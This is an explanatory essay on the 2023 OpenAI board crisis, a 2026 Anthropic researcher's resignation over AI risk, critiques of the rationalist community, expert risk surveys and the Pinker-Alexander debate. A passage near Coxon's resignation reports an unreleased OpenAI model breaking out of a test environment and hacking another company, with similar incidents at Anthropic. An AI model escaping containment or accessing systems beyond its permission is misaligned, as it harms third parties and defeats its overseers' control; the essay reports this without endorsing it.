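The press began to correct itself within weeks. In December the Times published a reconstruction based on more than 25 interviews, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It still described a conflict between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a bonanza, but its account of the decision was mostly about trust. Toner had co-written a paper praising Anthropic for holding back a product, and Altman had reprimanded her. He then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people who knew of the conversations. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations differently. The same month, people who spoke to TIME for *2023 CEO of the Year* (2023) said Altman had a pattern of letting others believe he agreed with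 them when he did not.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This account contradicts the Journal's subheading. But OpenAI had a stake in the findings and released only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

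Toner and McCauley, who had no wish to protect Altman, also said the issue was trust. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month, she and McCauley wrote in the Economist that senior leaders had complained to them of a "toxic culture of lying". Safety was part of their account, but mainly as something they felt they could not oversee because they could not rely on what Altman told them.

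Evidence from other people makes it less likely that Toner and McCauley chose this account because lying is a more respectable reason to fire someone than fear of doom. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom nobody had described as an effective altruist. The reporter Keach Hagey covered the same events in a 2025 book, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from it as an account of conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated for the New Yorker, with more than a hundred sources. The blog post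 *New Yorker investigation into Sam Altman and the 2023 OpenAI board firing* presents their central question as whether the board was right that Altman couldn't be trusted, whereas much of the press in 2023 had asked what the directors believed.

A weaker version of the first explanation still holds. The directors did worry about AI, which probably made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they thought dishonest. Karen Hao describes this mechanism in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, when she covers the earlier quarrel that led to Anthropic. She writes that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness as more than the usual manoeuvring of a Silicon Valley executive, because Amodei thought it could endanger humanity. A director who thinks this way could want a new chief executive without wanting slower development.

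The belief may also have affected how far the directors were willing to go. When OpenAI's executives protested that the board could not let the company die, Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Few company directors would say that, but OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, a structure Altman had helped to set up. That duty explains her remark at least as well as her philosophy does.

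People's behavior that week gives little support to the idea that their beliefs determined what they did. D'Angelo voted with the effective altruists, though the press had shown no tie between him and their movement. Sutskever, who feared AI as much as anyone there, had earlier joined a discussion about removing Toner. Three days after the firing he signed the letter demanding that the board resign, though he presumably still feared AI. Hagey reports that shortly before the firing, Peter Thiel warned Altman at a dinner that Yudkowsky had programmed half the people in Altman's company. After the firing, more than 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave with Altman, so if Thiel was right about what they believed, most of those who shared Yudkowsky's views sided with Altman.

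### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Coxon himself said that fear of AI was involved in his resignation from Anthropic. The 27-year-old researcher announced it on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he warned of coming systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. Coxon suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making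 models more capable.

His complaint was narrower than many headlines implied. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He told Axios the next day (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected it would have to cut corners later if the race went on. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest after six.

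Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate covered a longer period than Coxon's claim, which was that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, three or four years away.

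Hubinger's reply shows that Coxon had not invented the belief he attributed to his colleagues. It is weaker evidence of where the belief came from, since Hubinger had himself worked at MIRI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, names two more Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. But Benton had left in August with a warning of his own, and he already knew Coxon as a teammate on the British mathematical olympiad team, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), ChinaTechNews's summary of a Wall Street Journal profile.

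The Journal's profile, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), described Coxon's rationalist background. After Cambridge, he joined London's rationalist circles and lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and events venue where several future AI insiders also spent time. He has since said that he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some of the practices associated with the movement. But according to the summary, his interest in the danger of AI began before he joined those circles. He came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, watched AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and had what he called his "wow" moment with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, as he was graduating.

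Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, thought most reporters had left out what mattered about Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the companies to change them from inside and then chose when to act, rather than a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel cites the fellowship at Newspeak House, which had reportedly taken money from EA funds, and a 2022 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he admits that the amount of the scholarship is "online gossip". He also points to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that has advised people to take jobs at AI labs and influence them from within.

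Goertzel is right that the belief came before the job and that stories of a sudden awakening misled readers. He is also partly right about the publicity. Paddo notes that the Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), repeats a claim by the publication Pirate Wires, based on unnamed sources, that a PR firm booked Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had said he was working with no outside organisation. Even if true, the claim is about how he announced his decision and doesn't explain why he made it.

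The evidence for a long-laid plan is much weaker. A scholarship and a fellowship show whom Coxon knew and who once paid him, but not what he meant to do when he joined OpenAI. Pretraining is also an odd job for an infiltrator, because it makes models more capable, which he later wanted to halt. According to the summary, while at OpenAI he wasn't very alarmed when he noticed safety staff leaving, and he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

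Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did and was never the loudest critic. Unlike Goertzel, DePue had worked with Coxon, though a colleague would not necessarily know his private plans. Their descriptions of him conflict less than they seem to, because worry about AI had become common in these companies. Lichtenberg reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had quit in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023.

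Coxon held the belief and plainly acted on it. It is harder to say whether he would have stayed without his rationalist years. He had feared AI for most of a decade and spent three years building it, so the fear alone can't explain why he left in September 2026. The events of that summer explain the timing better. In July, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported similar incidents soon afterwards, and in late August the research organisation METR found that the OpenAI episode had been worse than it first appeared. Coxon called this "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even that work would make him complicit in the race.

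Coxon's friends may have influenced his decision to resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now runs a group that forecasts the course of AI, had urged him towards resigning on a walk through the Berkeley campus. This is better evidence of the network's influence than anything in Goertzel's post, because it concerns the decision itself. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had no rationalist background, left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning, and Hubinger, who had that background and publicly agreed with Coxon, kept his job.

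## The comparison with a religion, and the argument for dismissing the warnings

Within ten days of Coxon's resignation, commentators were citing his rationalist past as a reason to doubt the warning. Their picture of the rationalist community owed much to three long articles published between March 2023 and August 2025, which rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

### Three portraits

Ellen Huet's March 2023 article in Bloomberg Businessweek is the most serious, because it concerns harm to people. Eight women told her that sexual harassment and abuse were common among the rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers of the Bay Area. Some said that influential older men had used the scene's acceptance of polyamory to gain more partners. Huet also described how Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, linked her psychotic episode to the ideas and pressures around her.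 These allegations and personal accounts are enough to suggest a real problem, but eight interviews can't show whether abuse was more common there than in other young, mostly male technology circles.

"Among the A.I. Doomsayers", Andrew Marantz's March 2024 article in the New Yorker, draws largely on dinner parties hosted by Katja Grace, who runs a small Berkeley research group called AI Impacts. Paul Crowley, the Google programmer who had so shaken Chivers, was there and put his p(doom) well above 80 per cent. Grace said only that hers was between 10 and 90. Marantz enjoyed the comedy of group houses with home-made secular rituals and a lot of cuddling, but he also reported the guests' arguments, and one guest doubted that intelligence was dangerous in itself. He left open whether the scene was a delusional bubble, but was surer that it was a very small world whose members were involved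 in one another's jobs, money and love lives.

In *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), Cade Metz explicitly compares rationalism to a religion. The article is set at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that the organisation behind LessWrong bought for $16.5 million. Metz calls it a temple and points out the stained glass. People meet there every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study", and each December hundreds of rationalists gather elsewhere in the area to mark the winter solstice with songs about technology and speeches about the possible end of the world. The head of the organisation refused Metz a tour, so some of his description of the inside comes from Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who had spent a summer there.

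Two of Metz's experts supplied the religious vocabulary. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told him that "religion is text and story and ritual" and that all of it applied here. That definition is too broad, since a Burns supper also has text, story and ritual. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, made the more substantial complaint that cultish religions get people to neglect present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future". But the two sides disagree about whether the future in question is fantastical, and his comparison can't settle that.

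The same few people appear repeatedly in this coverage. Joseph appears in Huet's and Metz's articles, Crowley in Chivers's book and Marantz's article, and Taylor in Huet's article and Metz's recorded conversation with Davis. A reader who has seen all of it may feel that the evidence is accumulating, even though some of it comes from the same people.

### Whether "cult" is the right word

The fatal shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025 gave reporters a much darker example to associate with the word "cult". They wrote at length about the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists who had come out of the Bay Area rationalist scene and then turned against its institutions.

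The closest look at how such groups form is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk that August and based on interviews with ten people. Brennan has close ties to the community. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, Marantz had described Asterisk as the AI safety scene's house journal, and Brennan was the master of ceremonies at the solstice Metz described. But Brennan interviewed people who would not have talked to Metz.

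Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, inside a wider community Brennan calls "remarkably functional". Brennan says three of the groups did serious harm. The Zizians are linked to six violent deaths. Brennan describes the leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, as an alleged rapist. At Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology, some researchers came to believe in demons, and rival factions fought with occult rituals.

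The wider community doesn't fit the usual picture of a cult. Yudkowsky has stayed out of most efforts to organise it, spends time with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his readers to do anything. But Brennan still puts some of the blame on the ideas. Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as a cover for a leader's control, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs were the main cause. Brennan thinks the Zizians' violence followed from an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened, and admits that this is speculative, since the group has no former members to ask. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on whatever an argument implies, even if that means breaking the rules. This can be admirable, but it is dangerous when the argument is unsound.

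Fear of AI also played a part. Some people who believed extinction was near but lacked the skills to work on preventing it attached themselves to any project that promised to help. Small quarrels then seemed to affect the fate of humanity. Groups with a practical task did better. Residents of an early rationalist house remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job, while members of the harmful groups recalled ten-hour conversations about one another's motives.

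One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan had no comparison group, so the interviews can't show whether this is true. They do support a distinction between the community and the small groups that form at its edge, which headlines erase when they use the word "cult".

### The dismissal argument

The argument for dismissing the warnings about AI has two premises, that they come from this community and that the community is unreliable. The conclusion is that the warnings deserve little trust.

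Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal American news site Talking Points Memo, made a careful version of this argument there on 17 September 2026, in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He had just read the Wall Street Journal's profile of Coxon. He wrote that effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily now), at least in their popular versions, were a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and that it gave him pause to find so many doomers among their followers. Marshall said he had no expertise in AI, and he cautioned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using ERL as his abbreviation for the three movements.

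Jeff Jarvis, a media critic, made a similar complaint in the Wall Street Journal, using the label TESCREAL. Timnit Gebru, a former Google AI researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one bundle of ideas with roots in eugenics. The seven do overlap, as Yudkowsky's own path through transhumanism shows. But the bundle also includes people who want AI built as fast as possible and expect it to bring paradise. Belonging to it is therefore weak evidence of whether someone expects AI to kill us, and no evidence of whether that person is right.

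On his podcast, Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, discussed the subject with Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Adam Becker, a science journalist. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Becker attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future partly on scientific grounds. His scientific arguments don't depend on what the rationalists are like as people, so anyone who disagrees with them has to answer them on their merits.

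The claim that the community is unreliable needs to specify what it is unreliable about. Harassment at parties is a reason to avoid them, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a machine will pursue the goal its makers intended. Brennan's interviews are more relevant because they concern how rationalists reason. Brennan advises trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets, above all when it concludes that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. Yudkowsky's case for doom can be doubted on those grounds. Yet Brennan also credits rationalists with being right about the coronavirus and early in warning about AI, and observes that their clearest successes concern events in the world, while their worst failures concern human psychology.

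Even if both premises were true, they would show only that the warnings are weak evidence of danger. When a smoke alarm often goes off by mistake, hearing it is weak evidence of a fire, but it's no reason to think the house isn't on fire. You would have to go and look, or ask somebody else.

### Who else is worried

The premise that the warnings come from rationalists is partly true of their history but plainly false of the people who now give them. Hinton is the usual counterexample, but Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, is perhaps more instructive. Bengio told Marantz that he had known the theoretical arguments for decades and had ranked the danger with an asteroid strike, until ChatGPT came out and he saw how quickly the models were improving. He may have got the argument from others, but evidence from his own field changed his mind. Yann LeCun, the third winner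 that year, isn't persuaded, so prizes don't settle the matter either.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most of the respondents were academics without a company affiliation.

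Katja Grace, Marantz's host, has led all four rounds of this survey. Her group began as an offshoot of MIRI, and she once worked for Yudkowsky. Marantz reports that when a guest at one of her dinners mentioned a recent post by Scott Alexander, she replied that she and Alexander were dating, on and off and not exclusively. Alexander is defending the warnings with a survey by a fellow rationalist he has been close to, which is a fair reason to examine its method carefully.

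AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses possible response bias in the survey, mostly by reference to the 2023 round. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied, roughly 15 per cent. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best check is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of the risk of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group's.

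That check makes it very unlikely that worried activists produced the result. It also means that much of the result comes from people who had barely considered the question, and the FAQ describes the numbers as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. There can also be wide disagreement behind a median. On one version of the 2023 question, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those numbers with the answers of people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean before the event was 50.5 per cent. The wording and date differed, but the gap gives some idea of what a self-selected sample can look like.

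The 2024 figure looks higher than the 5 per cent of the year before, but part of the difference may come from the wording, since one of the 2023 versions already had a median of 10 per cent. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, though they could have reasons unrelated to extinction.

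### Checks that are not independent

The same facts support a better argument than the one for dismissing the warnings. Outsiders often judge a warning by how many separate organizations support it. If the people who test AI models, fund the research and campaign for laws are friends and former colleagues who get their money from the same sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share the same mistakes.

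Marantz's article contains much of the evidence. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly every AI safety initiative. When an employee of one organisation it supported asked about its policy on conflicts of interest, the only response was laughter. Paul Christiano co-founded AI Impacts with Grace, then his girlfriend. He worked at OpenAI, then left to start a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's models. The testing group METR, whose report on the OpenAI break-out helped alarm Coxon, grew out of that nonprofit. By August 2025, according to Metz, Christiano was leading safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman told Metz that the two movements had built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem to spread, amplify and validate their ideology".

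None of this shows that any particular finding is wrong. In a small field that most people ignored for twenty years, the researchers were bound to know one another, and they needed funding from somewhere. But it does give reporters reason to ask whether anyone outside the circle supports a finding. The OpenAI break-out passes that test, because OpenAI disclosed it first, and no company gains much from announcing that its model has hacked another firm. A forecast that three linked organisations endorse has in effect one source. The same test applies to reassurance from people who hold shares in AI companies.

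### The backlash of September 2026

Cruder versions of the argument spread quickly on social media after Coxon resigned. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading them. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but they became much more common just after the resignation.

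Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry or the Trump administration. They included the industry's campaign group Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who thought the fear was industry hype.

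Johnston also has a stake in this. He runs The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct and lists Model Republic, where his article appeared, among its initiatives. He discussed the subpoena he had received from OpenAI on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigner on AI risk.

A more important weakness in Johnston's method is that he chose the accounts because they were pushing the attack, so he can say which of them were loudest but not how much of the public's scepticism came from industry. A sudden rise on all nine lines might mean coordination, or just that dozens of people had read the same news. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, but he didn't analyse their posts in the same way. Even if he proved that industry had run a campaign, the criticisms would still have to be judged on their merits, just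 as Coxon's friendships don't show that Coxon is wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, judged Coxon's claim separately from Coxon himself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejected Coxon's timetable for extinction outright, but first defended him against false statements about his career and a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the labs believed, but less well placed to say whether they were right.

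### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, who had signed the 2020 petition to protect Alexander's surname, became his chief opponent that autumn. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate, but Pinker declined, saying that debates are a poor way to find the truth. He replied instead with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), which accepts that AI is dangerous but suggests that doomerism may make things worse.

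Pinker's first argument was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that increases from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, more computing power doesn't automatically give a system more mastery.

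*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answers that the case for worry needs nothing so grand. It argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human intelligence. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

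Alexander has much the stronger case on the record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome their failures on simple arithmetic problems about trophies on a table. The next generation did, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's point about experiment is harder to answer, since even a brilliant chemist has to wait for the reaction. That is a reason to expect slower progress in some fields, but it doesn't show that a very capable machine would be safe. Alexander's evidence is about ability, so it doesn't show what goals such a machine would have.

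In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute on 23 November at much greater length. He began with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that 2027 was six weeks away. The jab is a little unfair, because its authors gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, and the passage Pinker quotes dates the killing to mid-2030. He also criticised Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points". That objection applies equally to the researchers' surveys, and would apply to Pinker's own confidence if he put a number on it.

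Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and said he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels. But most of the exchange concerned what intelligence is and how far it can go, and a reader can follow it without knowing about the rationalists' living arrangements. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter in Rand's voice, the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) pointed out how much the two men had in common. Both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it.
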